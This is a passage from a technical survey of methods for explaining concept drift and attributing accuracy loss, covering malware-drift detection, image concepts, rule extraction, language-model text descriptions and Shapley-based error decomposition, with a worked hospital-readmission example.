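The team tested detection on eight families of Android malware and on network attacks, each time leaving one family or attack out of the training data. The average F1 score was 0.96 on both datasets. They tested the explanations by measuring how far the altered cases still were from the centre.

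| Method | Malware family FakeDoc | Network attack Infiltration |
|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 5.36 | 11.72 |
| Random features | 5.42 | 11.55 |
| Features chosen to cross the boundary | 3.96 | 6.18 |
| CADE | 0.07 | 2.35 |

This comparison favours CADE because its search minimises the distance that the test measures, but the gap is still wide enough to support the argument against using boundaries. The comparison doesn't test whether the chosen features mean anything to an analyst. For that, the team relies on case studies in which the features matched the malware's behaviour.

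CADE detects only unfamiliar cases, so it would miss the change in the hospital example, where the training data already contain older emergency patients and only their number has grown. People also cannot interpret its compressed numbers. *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024) addresses this second problem by training a contrastive autoencoder to also recognise a chosen set of software behaviours.

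### Relevance maps and visual concepts

A relevance map colours the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. LIME, a common method for making one, produces many variations of the image, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple model, usually linear, to the results. The simple model's weights are the relevances.

Hinder and colleagues applied LIME to a time model for images of lines. Every image contained a vertical line before the change and a horizontal line after it, either alone or as part of a cross. LIME marked pixels along the vertical midline as evidence for "before" and pixels to the left and right of it as evidence for "after". These maps are correct, and they are easy to read because the lines are always in the middle. In the fox photographs, the animal's position varies, so each map would apply to only one picture. A map also depends heavily on how LIME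 varies the image, and it does not show what replaced the marked part.

Roberts, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Conceptualizing Concept Drift*, wanted an explanation that covers a whole stream of images. They use *concept activation vectors*, which are directions in a network's internal numbers that correspond to recognisable patterns, such as a patch of white fur. The procedure has four steps:

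1. Convert each image into non-negative numbers with a pretrained network.
2. Train a time model on those numbers. Separately, cut the images into patches and extract ten concepts from each period, so that each image is approximately a weighted sum of the twenty.
3. For each image, mask concepts and measure how much of the resulting variation in the time model's prediction is due to each one.
4. For each period, count how often each concept is the most important one in an image.

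The second step uses non-negative matrix factorisation to extract the concepts. It approximates the table of patches $A$ by a product $UV^{\top}$, where $V$ contains the concepts and $U$ their weights, and no entry may be negative. Concepts therefore cannot cancel each other out, which tends to make them look like parts of an image.

The result is a bar chart with two shares for each concept. In one stream, red wolves and Arctic foxes disappeared while white wolves and grey foxes arrived. The concepts found only before the change corresponded to a red wolf's body and an Arctic fox's head and fur. Those found only afterwards corresponded to a white wolf's head and body and a grey fox's body. Timber wolves and red foxes had not drifted, and their faces appeared in both periods. Unlike a set of counterfactuals, the chart also shows what stayed the same.

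To test whether one concept per image is enough, the team built a simple classifier that finds an image's most important concept and looks up the period in which that concept more often ranks first. They compared it with the time model on streams of 500 images, repeating the comparison 50 times with a new random choice of which classes drifted.

| Stream | Time model's accuracy | Simple classifier's accuracy | Agreement between the two |
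|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 82% | 79% | 83% |
| Wolves and foxes | 79% | 77% | 85% |

The simple classifier is almost as accurate as the time model, but the two give different answers on about one image in six. It therefore summarises the drift fairly well but doesn't reliably explain why the time model dated a particular image as it did. The concept names are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the method outputs only patches, and the people who described them as wolves and foxes had planted those animals in the data themselves. Because the method extracts concepts from each period separately, it can list an unchanged pattern twice, which may then look like one pattern that vanished and another that appeared.

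### Logical rules

A rule states the conditions under which a case belongs to one period or the other. A decision tree can describe the hospital's drift with just two rules. A patient over 65 probably comes from the later period if the admission was an emergency, and from the earlier period if it was planned. For images, someone first has to define the terms that the rules use.

Basci, Greco and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Concept Drift via Neuro-Symbolic Rules*, used CelebA, a set of about 202,000 photographs of faces with human labels for 40 attributes. They trained a network to classify faces as male or not, leaving all men with earrings out of the training data. Its accuracy was 98 percent on ordinary later images but 89 percent on about 1,400 images of men with earrings. The team then described every image by its attributes and fitted decision trees, in which each path is a rule,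 to these descriptions. They fitted one tree to imitate the gender classifier and another to separate drifted images from the rest.

Under the rules for the drift, an image without earrings has not drifted, and one with earrings and a beard but no lipstick has. With trees at most five levels deep, the rules agreed with 97 percent of the drift labels and about 90 percent of the gender classifier's answers. The rules for the gender classifier point to the same cause, since every rule that requires earrings ends in "not male".

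Those last rules are a good hypothesis about why the network makes mistakes on these images, but they overstate how often it does. They would misclassify every man with earrings, whereas the network classified 89 percent of them correctly. The tree learned from images in which no man wore earrings, so it could not learn how the network classifies men who do.

A second problem, more serious in practice, is that the rules come from human labels, which a deployed system would not have for new images. Basci and colleagues built two automatic attribute detectors from the network's internal numbers. On ordinary images, these detected whether earrings were present with 76 and 83 percent accuracy. On the drifted images, both scored 0, which shows that drift can disable the detector an analyst needs to explain it. With either detector, the first drift rule would classify every drifted image as unaffected.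 The team points out that men's earrings are small and easily lost in the network's later layers. The training data probably contributed too, because a detector trained only on earrings worn by women can use other signs of gender to guess whether earrings are present.

Rules are easier to use when the data already consist of named properties. *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026) generates a set of rules for each malware family at different times and compares the sets, so analysts can read how the family evolved. The method detected drift with 92 percent accuracy across six families, but that figure does not measure how good the explanations are. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) extends the idea to rules taken from decision trees.

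### Descriptions in words

For text, the most natural explanation is a sentence such as "recent letters complain more often about waiting times". An analyst can give a language model samples from both periods and ask how they differ. The answer will sound plausible even if it is false, so recent research has focused on making such descriptions more reliable and checking them.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use a different tool for the search, a *sparse autoencoder*. It rewrites a language model's internal activity as a long list of numbers, almost all zero at any moment. Each number tends to respond to one recognisable concept. A language model names each concept by comparing ten phrases that activate its number with ten that do not. To compare two sets of texts, the team computes how often each of about 61,500 named concepts occurs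 in each set and selects those with the largest differences. A language model condenses these into at most ten hypotheses. Another then judges whether each hypothesis applies to each text, which gives a verified difference in frequency between the sets.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on film descriptions of different genres and answers written in different tones, where they knew the true differences. A language model scored the five leading concepts, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related concept and 0 for an unrelated one. The average was 0.75 for the film descriptions and 0.8 for the answers. They also used the method to compare chatbots and found that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities more often than nine other models, with a verified difference of 20 points. The method's hypotheses showed larger verified differences on average than those from methods that used only language models,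 which also cost two to eight times as much. When they applied the method to change over time, they found that successive OpenAI models gave increasingly nuanced answers that acknowledge trade-offs.

Like single-feature tests, this comparison misses concepts that are each as common as before but now occur together. The team has a separate search for such pairs, which an analyst could run on each period. They planted 10 unusual texts, such as Croatian texts full of emojis, among 990 others, and the search found the planted combinations. Whether a language model given the same texts found them depended on the order of the texts, even at its least random setting.

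A difference between two sets of texts can also come from their subjects. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares a model before and after a modification by giving both versions the same prompts and grouping them by topic. A language model proposes one hypothesis for each topic. The method then tests whether each hypothesis distinguishes the two versions' texts, and corrects for the number of hypotheses. With drifting data, nobody can hold the prompts fixed, but grouping by topic still helps to separate an increase in letters about surgery from a change in how angry those letters are.

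Testing a method on differences planted in the data is a stricter check, because the right answer is known exactly. *What's the Difference?* (2025) builds test sets by replacing words and phrases according to fixed rules. In one set, the only systematic difference is the gender of pronouns, and in another, informal phrases replace formal ones.

An analyst can score a description of the change by treating it as a crude time model. If a yes/no statement is true of a share $p_1$ of the earlier cases and $p_2$ of the later ones, its ROC-AUC is $0.5 + (p_2 - p_1)/2$. In the hospital example, "the patient is over 65 and an emergency" is true of 10 percent of the earlier cases and 30 percent of the later ones, so it scores 0.60. "The patient is an emergency" is true of 20 and 40 percent and also scores 0.60, although it leaves out that only older patients were affected. To tell the two apart, the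 analyst has to check the vaguer statement within each age group. With text, the analyst should do this on documents that were not used to write the description, and hide their dates from the judge.

The scores are not very stable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the texts, the random draw of examples, the language model that writes the labels and the wording, and found that these choices account for most of the variation in scores for concept labels. A small difference between two descriptions' scores therefore means little. Some changes also cannot be detected from the text. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the example of a change in who wrote or labelled the documents. If the hospital replaced the staff who code its letters, a description based on the letters alone could not reveal the change.

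### Choosing a format

Hinder and colleagues rate the running time of relevance maps as medium and that of counterfactuals as high. They also suggest a simpler format that omits the alteration step and shows prototypes with a graph of when similar cases occur. This format also suits gradual drift.

| Format | What a user learns | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes with dates | Which kinds of case came or went | Clustering | The user overlooks the relevant detail |
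| Counterfactual pairs | How a typical case would differ in the other period | Search for realistic alterations | Unrealistic images, arbitrary pairings |
| CADE | What separates a new case from the nearest known class | Labelled classes | Misses changes in how common known cases are |
| Relevance map | Which part of a case reveals its date | Many predictions per case | No direction |
| Concept chart | Which patterns came, went or stayed | Many predictions per image | Patches that nobody can name |
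| Rules | Which conditions separate old from new | Labelled attributes | The decisive attribute is missing or undetected |
| Description in words | A statement that anyone can read | Language-model calls for each text | Plausible but vague or false |

It makes sense to begin with dated prototypes, which a counterfactual method requires anyway, and to compute alterations only when people cannot see how the old cases differ from the new. A short set of rules is usually enough for data with named features, such as the hospital's. Concept charts are more useful for large image streams in which several things may have changed at once. A description in words should come with a few real texts from each period, including exceptions, so that readers can judge how well it fits.

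## Tracing a fall in accuracy to its cause

A correct explanation of a drift may not show why the model now gets 18 percent of patients wrong instead of 10, which is what the hospital's manager would ask first. A time model learns whatever distinguishes later records from earlier ones, and much of that may not affect the deployed model.

### Drift without harm, and harm without visible drift

The model's overall error is the average of its error rates in the four groups, weighted by their size. A new mix of patients therefore affects the overall error only if it shifts patients between groups with different error rates. Before the change, the error rate was 10 percent for both younger emergency patients and older planned patients. If 300 younger emergency patients had replaced 300 older planned patients, the total variation distance would have been 0.3, more than the 0.2 that the hospital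 actually saw. A time model would have detected this easily, yet the overall error would have stayed at exactly 10 percent. Input drift can also reduce the error, which would fall by 4 percentage points if the hospital now returned to its old mix of patients.

Outcome drift can also leave overall accuracy unchanged. Suppose the mix of patients had stayed the same while the error rate rose from 5 to 10 percent among younger planned patients and fell from 10 to 5 percent among older planned patients. Each group has 400 patients, so the total number of mistakes would not change. The best answer for each group would also stay the same.

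Accuracy can also fall where the inputs look the same, as it did among the younger planned patients. The deployed model makes 40 more mistakes about them than before, and no study of the inputs could find those mistakes.

Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2026), in *Real vs. Virtual Drift*, tested many researchers' belief that input drift is less serious than outcome drift. They used five real data streams, including electricity prices and credit-card transactions, and five artificial ones. To separate the two kinds of drift in the real streams, they trained a random forest to predict the outcome from the features and the period, which let them assign outcomes from one period to inputs from another. They then trained five kinds of model on 400 cases each and tested them on new cases with no drift, with input drift alone and with outcome drift alone.

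On the artificial streams, outcome drift was more likely than input drift to lower a model's score. On the real streams, input drift was slightly more likely to do so for every model except a linear support vector machine, even though the team had flipped labels in some streams to strengthen the outcome drift. The random forest may have missed some of the natural outcome drift, which would make that drift look milder than it was. Even so, the experiment gives good reason not to assume that drift is harmless when it affects only the inputs.

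### What drift does to the best available model

The type of drift does not determine whether the deployed model has become worse or whether a better one is now available, and these are separate questions. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of input drift that moves the best decision boundary. A square is divided into quarters, and the outcome is 1 in the upper right and lower left quarters and 0 in the other two. All cases come from the left half of the square before the change and from the right half after it. The rule that links inputs to outcomes stays the same, so this is pure input drift.

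On the left half, the best straight boundary is the horizontal midline, with label 1 below it and 0 above. The right half has the same boundary with the labels swapped. A linear model trained before the change classifies every earlier case correctly but misclassifies every later one.

A decision tree can represent all four quarters at once. Hinder and colleagues conclude that, for a model this flexible, input drift alone never forces an analyst to discard old training data. The analyst still has to add new data, because a tree trained only on the left half would also split at the midline and fail just as badly on the right. Nothing in its training data showed that horizontal position matters.

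The example is not a special case. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*, prove that some input drift of this kind exists for every class of yes/no classifiers with limited flexibility, apart from classes with very few models. They measure flexibility by the *VC dimension* $d$, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible combination. For straight lines in a plane, $d$ is 3. The proof goes as follows:

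1. Take $d$ points that the class can label in every combination, and add one more point that it can label either way.
2. By the definition of $d$, some labelling of all $d+1$ points is beyond every model in the class. Use that labelling in both periods.
3. Let the first $d$ points occur only before the change and the extra point only after it.

Each period has a model that is perfect in it, but no single model is perfect in both. The labels never changed, so only the inputs drifted.

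The second proof, that outcome drift can leave the best model alone, works by counting. There are $2^m$ ways to label $m$ points. A result called Sauer's lemma shows that, once $m$ exceeds $d$, the class can produce at most $(em/d)^d$ of them. A model makes between 0 and $m$ mistakes, so there are at most

$$(m+1)\left(\frac{em}{d}\right)^{d}$$

combinations of a model and its number of mistakes. Now match each of the $2^m$ labellings with the model that fits it best and the number of mistakes that this model makes. With enough points, there are more labellings than combinations, so two different labellings must share the same best model and the same number of mistakes. If one of them gives the outcomes before the change and the other the outcomes after it, there is outcome drift, but neither the best model nor its error has changed. For straight lines, 16 points are enough, because they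 have 65,536 labellings and at most about 51,800 combinations.

These proofs show that such drifts exist, but not that they are common. Hinder and colleagues (2022) show that if the lowest error any model of a given class can reach has stayed the same, a rise in the error of a well-trained model of that class is a reliable sign that retraining would help. The hospital example does not meet this condition, because the lowest possible error with its two features rose from 10 to 18 percent.

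Experiments also support Oda's point that an error-based detector cannot identify the type of drift. Hinder and colleagues built streams with outcome drift at one point and input drift alone at three others, then ran error-based detectors on them. A detector that reacted to every drift of either kind would get an F1 score of 0.33 for finding the outcome drift. On electricity data, six of the eight combinations of model and detector scored lower.

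### Splitting the added error

Since neither the inputs nor the total error shows what went wrong, the analyst has to combine them. Let $e_t(x)$ be the deployed model's error rate for cases with input $x$ at time $t$, with 0 for the earlier period and 1 for the later one. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, split the added error into two parts, which in this notation are

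$$\mathrm{Err}_1-\mathrm{Err}_0=\underbrace{\sum_x \big[P_1(x)-P_0(x)\big]\,e_0(x)}_{\text{input part}}+\underbrace{\sum_x P_1(x)\,\big[e_1(x)-e_0(x)\big]}_{\text{outcome part}} .$$

The input part is how much the error would change if the mix of cases changed but every group kept its old error rate. The outcome part is the further change in error from the groups' new error rates.

With the new mix and the old error rates, the hospital's model would make 20 + 10 + 20 + 90 = 140 mistakes, or 14 percent. The input part is therefore 14 − 10 = 4 percentage points, and the outcome part is 18 − 14 = 4 points. The input part comes entirely from the over-65s, with 60 more mistakes on emergency patients and 20 fewer on planned ones. The outcome part comes entirely from younger planned patients. The two drifts lowered accuracy by the same amount, although the distances computed for them earlier were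 very different.

The order of the steps made no difference here because the two drifts affected different groups. In a variant of the example, the patient numbers change as before and the error rate for younger planned patients stays at 5 percent, but the error rate for older emergency patients rises from 30 to 40 percent. The overall error rises from 10 to 17 percent.

| | Old error rates | New error rates |
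|---|---|---|
| Old mix of patients | 10% | 11% |
| New mix of patients | 14% | 17% |

If the analyst changes the mix first, the input part is 4 points and the outcome part is 3. If the analyst changes the error rates first, the input part is 6 points and the outcome part is 1. The 2-point difference arises only when both changes occur. It comes from the 200 additional older emergency patients, each of whom is 10 points more likely to get a wrong prediction than an older emergency patient was before.

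The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, averages each drift's contribution over all possible orders. The input drift gets (4 + 6)/2 = 5 points and the outcome drift gets (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which splits the 2 disputed points equally. The equal split is a fair convention rather than a finding about the hospital, so an analyst who reports 5 and 2 should also report how many points were in dispute.

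### More than two causes

"The inputs changed" is a vague diagnosis for a model with 30 features. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023; first circulated in 2022) introduced the general problem of dividing a change in performance among all the distributions that produce the data. Earlier work by Budhathoki and others had divided up the change in the data itself, but, as the hospital's distances show, that is a poor measure of harm to performance. Another method, from 2021, had used Shapley values for performance, but only for changes in the distributions of single features.

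The method of Zhang and colleagues starts from a causal graph that the analyst supplies. Each feature, and the outcome, has a *mechanism*, its distribution given its direct causes. For any set $C$ of mechanisms, let $v(C)$ be the change in error if the mechanisms in $C$ take their new form and all others keep their old one. With $n$ mechanisms, the share of mechanism $d$ is

$$\mathrm{Attr}(d)=\frac1n\sum_{C\,\not\ni\, d}\binom{n-1}{|C|}^{-1}\big[v(C\cup\{d\})-v(C)\big].$$

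The shares always add up to the total change in error. A mechanism gets zero if it did not change or if its change never affects the error. Shares can be negative because some changes reduce the error. In the hospital example, the three mechanisms are age, type of admission given age, and outcome given both. Age gets 0 points, and admission and outcome get 4 each. Permutation importance, by contrast, ranked age as a contributor to the drift because the time model uses it to predict a record's date.

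No records exist from a hospital with the new mix and the old outcomes, so the method approximates them by reweighting the old records. For each mechanism, the analyst trains one time model on the direct causes alone and another on the causes and the feature itself. The weight is the second model's odds of "after" divided by the first's. An older patient has even odds of coming from the later period, and an older emergency patient has odds of 3 to 1, so each older emergency patient in the earlier records gets a weight of 3. The same calculation works for outcomes. The 20 earlier mistakes about younger planned patients also get a weight of 3, which gives the 60 mistakes of the later period.

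The number of sets doubles with each added mechanism, so for large graphs the team approximates the Shapley values. The greater difficulty is that the answer depends on the graph. Suppose a model predicts illness whenever a patient has a fever. Before an epidemic, 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and during it 200 are. In both periods, 90 percent of ill patients and 10 percent of healthy ones have a fever. The model makes 100 mistakes in each period, so its error rate does not change. If the analyst draws the arrow from fever to illness, both mechanisms appear to have changed. The increase in fever gets +3 percentage points of error, and the increased chance that a patient with a fever is ill gets −3. If the arrow runs from illness to fever, the only change is that more people are ill, and that change gets zero. The second account is much better, but the error rates alone cannot show this.

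Zhang and colleagues make the same point with a linear model, and note that one cannot in general determine the direction of the arrows in a causal graph from data alone. They say the method may still give a reasonable explanation if the graph is wrong, but it tends to attribute the change to more mechanisms than necessary.

They tested the method on records from intensive care units. They removed some of the older patients from a training set of patients in the American Midwest, trained a model to predict deaths in hospital, and applied it to 250 patients in the South. The method attributed 30 percent of the loss in performance to age. When the team added older Midwestern patients to the training data, the model's score in the South improved by 10.8 percent, more than it did after retraining on the combined data or on the southern patients alone. Because the team had created the age difference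 deliberately, the experiment tests whether the method can find a known cause and whether the finding is useful. It does not show how the method performs when the graph is in doubt.

### When the periods barely overlap

Suppose the hospital had no older emergency patients before the change and 300 after it, and the deployed model makes 90 mistakes about them. These mistakes cannot be attributed to either input drift or outcome drift, because there is no old error rate for this group. Hinder and colleagues define outcome drift so that it is possible only for inputs that can occur both before and after the change.

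A little overlap is almost as bad. If the hospital had five such patients before the change, the old error rate would be estimated from only five outcomes, and each outcome would change the input part by 6 points. Zhang and colleagues assume that everything in the later period could also have occurred in the earlier one, which rules out a complete lack of overlap. Small overlap can still occur, and they report that their weights vary somewhat from sample to sample.

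A method by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, from 2023, avoids extreme weights by comparing outcomes on a *shared distribution*, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both periods:

$$s(x)\;\propto\;\frac{P_0(x)\,P_1(x)}{P_0(x)+P_1(x)} .$$

The time model again provides the weights. With periods of equal size, each earlier record is weighted by its predicted probability of "after", and each later record by its predicted probability of "before", so no weight can exceed 1. The analyst moves from the old mix to the shared one, switches from the old outcomes to the new ones while keeping that mix, and then moves to the new mix. For the hospital, the error rises from 10 percent to 11.1, then 15.5, then 18. The two changes of mix add 3.6 points in total, and the change in outcomes adds 4.4. The outcome part is larger than in the earlier breakdown because younger planned patients make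 up 44 percent of the shared mix but only 40 percent of each real one.

This method counts mistakes outside the overlap as part of the input drift. This is reasonable, but a large share attributed to input drift may then mean only that nobody knows how the model would have performed on such cases earlier.

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied this decomposition to census and traffic data, mostly to compare one American state with another. Outcome drift accounted for over half the loss in 87 percent of the 169 comparisons where a model lost more than 8 points of accuracy. The team suspects that missing features are responsible, since tables seldom record everything that affects an outcome such as income.

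This seems to contradict the finding that input drift does as much harm on real streams. The results probably differ because the teams compared different things. Two states can differ permanently in prices, laws and employers, none of which appear in a census record. Only one of the seven main comparisons by Liu and colleagues was between two dates. It followed public health insurance from 2010 to 2017, and outcome drift accounted for 13 percent of a 6.4-point loss. One case is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to apply the figure for states to a model that has only grown older.

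### Finding where the outcomes changed

Liu and colleagues named their collection of test cases WhyShift, and later papers use the name for their method of finding the affected region as well. The method works in four steps:

1. Train a time model, or in their case a model that tells one place from another, on the features alone.
2. Use its probabilities to weight both sets of records towards the shared distribution.
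3. Train one model of the outcome on the weighted earlier records and another on the weighted later ones.
4. Train a shallow decision tree to predict how far the two models disagree, and report the leaves where the disagreement is large.

In the hospital example, one model would give a 5 percent chance that the deployed model is wrong about younger patients with planned admissions, and the other would give 15 percent. The two would agree about everybody else, so the tree would isolate the younger planned patients. The models have to output probabilities for this to work, because their yes/no answers would be the same.

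Liu and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its accuracy was 81.7 percent in California, where they had trained it, and 71.4 percent in Puerto Rico. Outcome drift explained 89 percent of the drop. The tree identified college-educated people who worked full time in fields such as management, finance, law and education. When the team added a feature for how well a person speaks English, the drop shrank from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1.

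That is an impressive repair, and retraining on the old features would not have suggested it. But the tree's description of the region does not include language. A person had to look at the group and think of what might set its members apart in Puerto Rico. The team calls the case an illustration, not a rigorous analysis.

### Subgroups and the reasons for their losses

Accuracy can fall much further for some groups than it does on average. Singh and colleagues give the example of a readmission model that is 85 percent accurate at one hospital and 83 percent accurate at another. Some group of patients may have lost far more than two points, even though the average fell so little. Their method, SHIFT, searches for such groups separately for each kind of drift, because the people harmed by a change in the mix of patients may not be those harmed by a change in outcomes.

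In the hospital example, the new mix of patients alone would have raised the error among the over-65s from 14 to 22 percent. Among younger planned patients, the new outcomes raised it from 5 to 15 percent. A repair for one group would not reduce the error in the other.

The user of SHIFT first chooses the smallest subgroup size that matters and the largest acceptable fall in accuracy. SHIFT uses one part of the data to find the subgroup whose accuracy appears to have fallen the most, and the rest to test whether that fall exceeds the limit. If it does, SHIFT runs a second round of tests to check whether a change involving only a few features could explain the falls in all subgroups.

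SHIFT does not need a causal graph. Singh and colleagues argue that the true graph is seldom known, so they test simple candidate explanations instead of assuming them. (Harvineet Singh also co-wrote the paper by Zhang and colleagues.) The second round flags a set of features when the test *fails* to rule that set out. With little data, many explanations will survive simply because the test is weak, so a long list from a small sample is much less informative than a short list from a large one.

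In one case study, the team moved a readmission model from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many patients who cannot pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall, but by 15.4 points in a subgroup with 42 percent of the patients. The number of earlier emergency department visits was the leading explanation both for drift in the inputs and for drift in their relation to the outcome. This made the team suspicious, because a feature that is defined differently at each hospital will show both kinds of drift. They found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected this, the loss due to input drift was no longer statistically significant.

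A second study examined a model of health insurance coverage that was trained in Nebraska and applied in Louisiana. The team updated the model only for the affected subgroup, using only the demographic features that SHIFT had flagged. Its ROC-AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.75, compared with 0.73 after retraining for everybody on all features. The uncertainty ranges for 0.75 and 0.73 overlap, so the better reason for the targeted update is that it doesn't change predictions for people outside the subgroup.

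### A sparse correction to the old model

WhyShift trains two models and studies the difference between them. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, point out that each model has its own errors, and that these add up in the difference. The second model is especially unreliable soon after a change, when there are few new records. Their method, SGShift, keeps the old model and learns only a correction to it. For a yes/no outcome, let $s(x)$ be the old model's prediction expressed as log-odds. The method assumes that

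$$\log\frac{P_1(Y=1\mid x)}{P_1(Y=0\mid x)} = s(x)+\sum_j \delta_j x_j ,$$

and chooses the $\delta_j$ that fit the later records best, with a penalty proportional to $\sum_j|\delta_j|$. The penalty makes the correction *sparse*, meaning that most $\delta_j$ are exactly zero. The features with nonzero values are the explanation, and their signs show the direction of the change.

Such a correction can make an old fault look like drift. Suppose the model had always underestimated the risk for patients with kidney disease. The correction would raise their predicted risk, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that kidney disease had become more dangerous. A second version, SGShift-A, therefore adds an *absorption term*, a further correction $\omega$ that applies to both the earlier and later records. Its penalty is lighter than the one on $\delta$, so it absorbs any fault that both periods share,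 and $\delta$ accounts only for what is new.

The third version, SGShift-K, guards against selecting features by chance. It gives each feature a *knockoff*, an artificial copy with the same correlations to the other features but no information about the outcome beyond what the real features contain. Let $W_j$ be the size of feature $j$'s coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's. If a feature plays no part in the change, its $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of features with $W_j$ below $-t$ estimates how many irrelevant features have $W_j$ above $t$. The method selects the features with $W_j$ above $t$, setting $t$ high enough to keep the estimated share of false selections below a chosen limit. Because each set of knockoffs is random, it repeats the procedure with new ones.

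To compare methods, Lyu and colleagues took three sets of health records, generated artificial outcomes, and changed how a few randomly chosen features affected the outcome in the second group of patients. The table shows the average ROC-AUC for finding those features when the model under study was a different type from the one that generated the outcomes.

| Method | Diabetes readmission | COVID-19 | Hospital costs |
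|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse regression on the difference between two models | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WhyShift | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Difference in Shapley values between two models | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| SGShift | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SGShift-A | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| SGShift-K | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

SGShift-K also did best when more than 60 percent of the features had changed, scoring 0.82 to 0.93 in the same kind of setting. The knockoffs clearly help, but the case for the absorption term is weaker. It raised the score by only 0.02 on two datasets and lowered it by 0.05 on the third, even though it is meant to compensate for a mismatched model.

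The comparison favours SGShift somewhat, because the planted changes acted on the scale on which the method fits its correction, and because WhyShift is designed to find regions rather than rank features. A test with planted interactions between features is reassuring, since SGShift-K scored 0.89 without any interaction terms and no other method exceeded 0.78.

The method needs few new records. On the hospital-cost data, 100 later cases were enough to find over half the changed features at a 5 percent false-positive rate, and 500 were enough to find over 85 percent. Adding a formal limit on false selections, as SGShift-K does, can reduce the number of changed features found. With mismatched models and few changed features, SGShift-K found 91 percent of the changed features on the hospital-cost data but only 21 percent on the diabetes data. A short list from SGShift-K may therefore be reliable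 but still omit most of what changed.

With the original outcomes, nobody knows which features changed, so Lyu and colleagues asked how small a correction could restore the model's performance. In the three health datasets, a correction using less than a third of the features, and sometimes only one, recovered 90 percent of the loss. Reweighting the old records to match the new inputs recovered at most 15 percent. The team then trained income models in some states, applied them in others, and found 87 cases in which performance fell because of outcome drift. SGShift could repair all 87, using less than 5 percent of the features in many cases and never more than half.

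These results show that a small correction is often enough to repair a model. Many things may still have changed in the world, because one feature can stand in for several others that are correlated with it, a limitation stated in the paper. A repair is also not always possible. In the hospital example, the correction would rightly raise the predicted risk of a contradictory outcome for younger planned patients but, like retraining, it would not change any yes/no answer, so it would not restore any accuracy. The correction depends on "over 65" and "emergency admission", so the list of features would be the same as for the input drift, although the two drifts affect different patients.

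Lyu and colleagues trained models to predict hospitalisation using data from 11,268 COVID-19 patients diagnosed before 2022, and compared these patients with 2,219 diagnosed in January 2022, when the Omicron variant was spreading. Respiratory failure was the top-ranked feature with every type of model, and its correction was negative, meaning it had become a weaker sign that a patient would be admitted. This agrees with clinical studies that found less severe lung disease with Omicron, partly because the variant infects lung cells less easily.

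The agreement is encouraging, but the team knew what to expect. Some of the other selected features, such as "insurance claims" and "primary diagnosis", are harder to interpret because they describe how a case entered the records. The paper suggests that they reflect the greater role of other illnesses, but a change in record-keeping could have the same effect.

### The need for labels

Every method that estimates the outcome part requires known outcomes for at least some of the later cases. How many depends on which group the fall in accuracy affects. Among 100 later patients with known outcomes, about 40 would be younger patients with planned admissions. At the old error rate of 5 percent, the model would make five or more mistakes on these 40 slightly less than 5 percent of the time, so five mistakes would count as significant. At the new rate of 15 percent, it would do so 74 percent of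 the time. An analyst who already suspects this group therefore has a fair chance of detecting the change, but one who tests dozens of groups needs a stricter threshold and many more outcomes.

The result also depends on whose outcomes are known. If the hospital learns of a readmission only when the patient returns to the same building, and younger patients begin to go elsewhere, the recorded outcomes will change even though the patients' health does not. Even a correctly calculated decomposition will then show outcome drift.

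Without later outcomes, the hospital can still compute the input part, which needs only the old error rates and the new mix of patients, and it would estimate an error of 14 percent. Monitoring without labels, for example by tracking how the deployed model uses its features, can detect the other 4 points only if the inputs or predictions change along with the outcomes, and for the younger planned patients they don't.

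## Comparing how the model uses its features before and after

A hospital that counts readmissions within 30 days has to wait at least a month to find out whether its model's predictions were right. In the meantime, its analyst can run the deployed model on any patient, old or new, and study how each prediction depends on the features. If nobody has updated the model, this shows which changes in the inputs affect the predictions. If someone has retrained it or it learns continuously, the analyst can also find out how its mapping from features to predictions has changed.

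### Explanation shift

A time model responds to any feature that changed, including those the deployed model ignores. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, therefore compare feature attributions instead of features. They use Shapley values, which divide the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction among the features. An *explanation shift* is a change in the distribution of these attributions. To look for one, an analyst would:

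1. Set aside earlier records that played no part in training the deployed model.
2. Compute the attribution of every feature for each of these records and for each new record.
3. Train a classifier to tell the old attributions from the new ones.
4. Measure its ROC-AUC on held-out records.
5. If the value is clearly above 0.5, explain the classifier, for example by reading its weights.

The classifier is a time model that gets attributions instead of features, and it needs no outcomes.

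Suppose the hospital's model gives 2 points for an emergency admission and 1 point for being over 65, and bases its prediction on the total. For a score that adds up points, the attribution of feature $j$ is $a_j(x_j-\mu_j)$, where $a_j$ is the number of points and $\mu_j$ is the feature's average among the earlier patients. Of those patients, 20 percent were emergency admissions and 50 percent were over 65.

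| Group | Score | Attribution of "emergency" | Attribution of "over 65" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, planned | 0 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Younger, emergency | 2 | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| Older, planned | 1 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Older, emergency | 3 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

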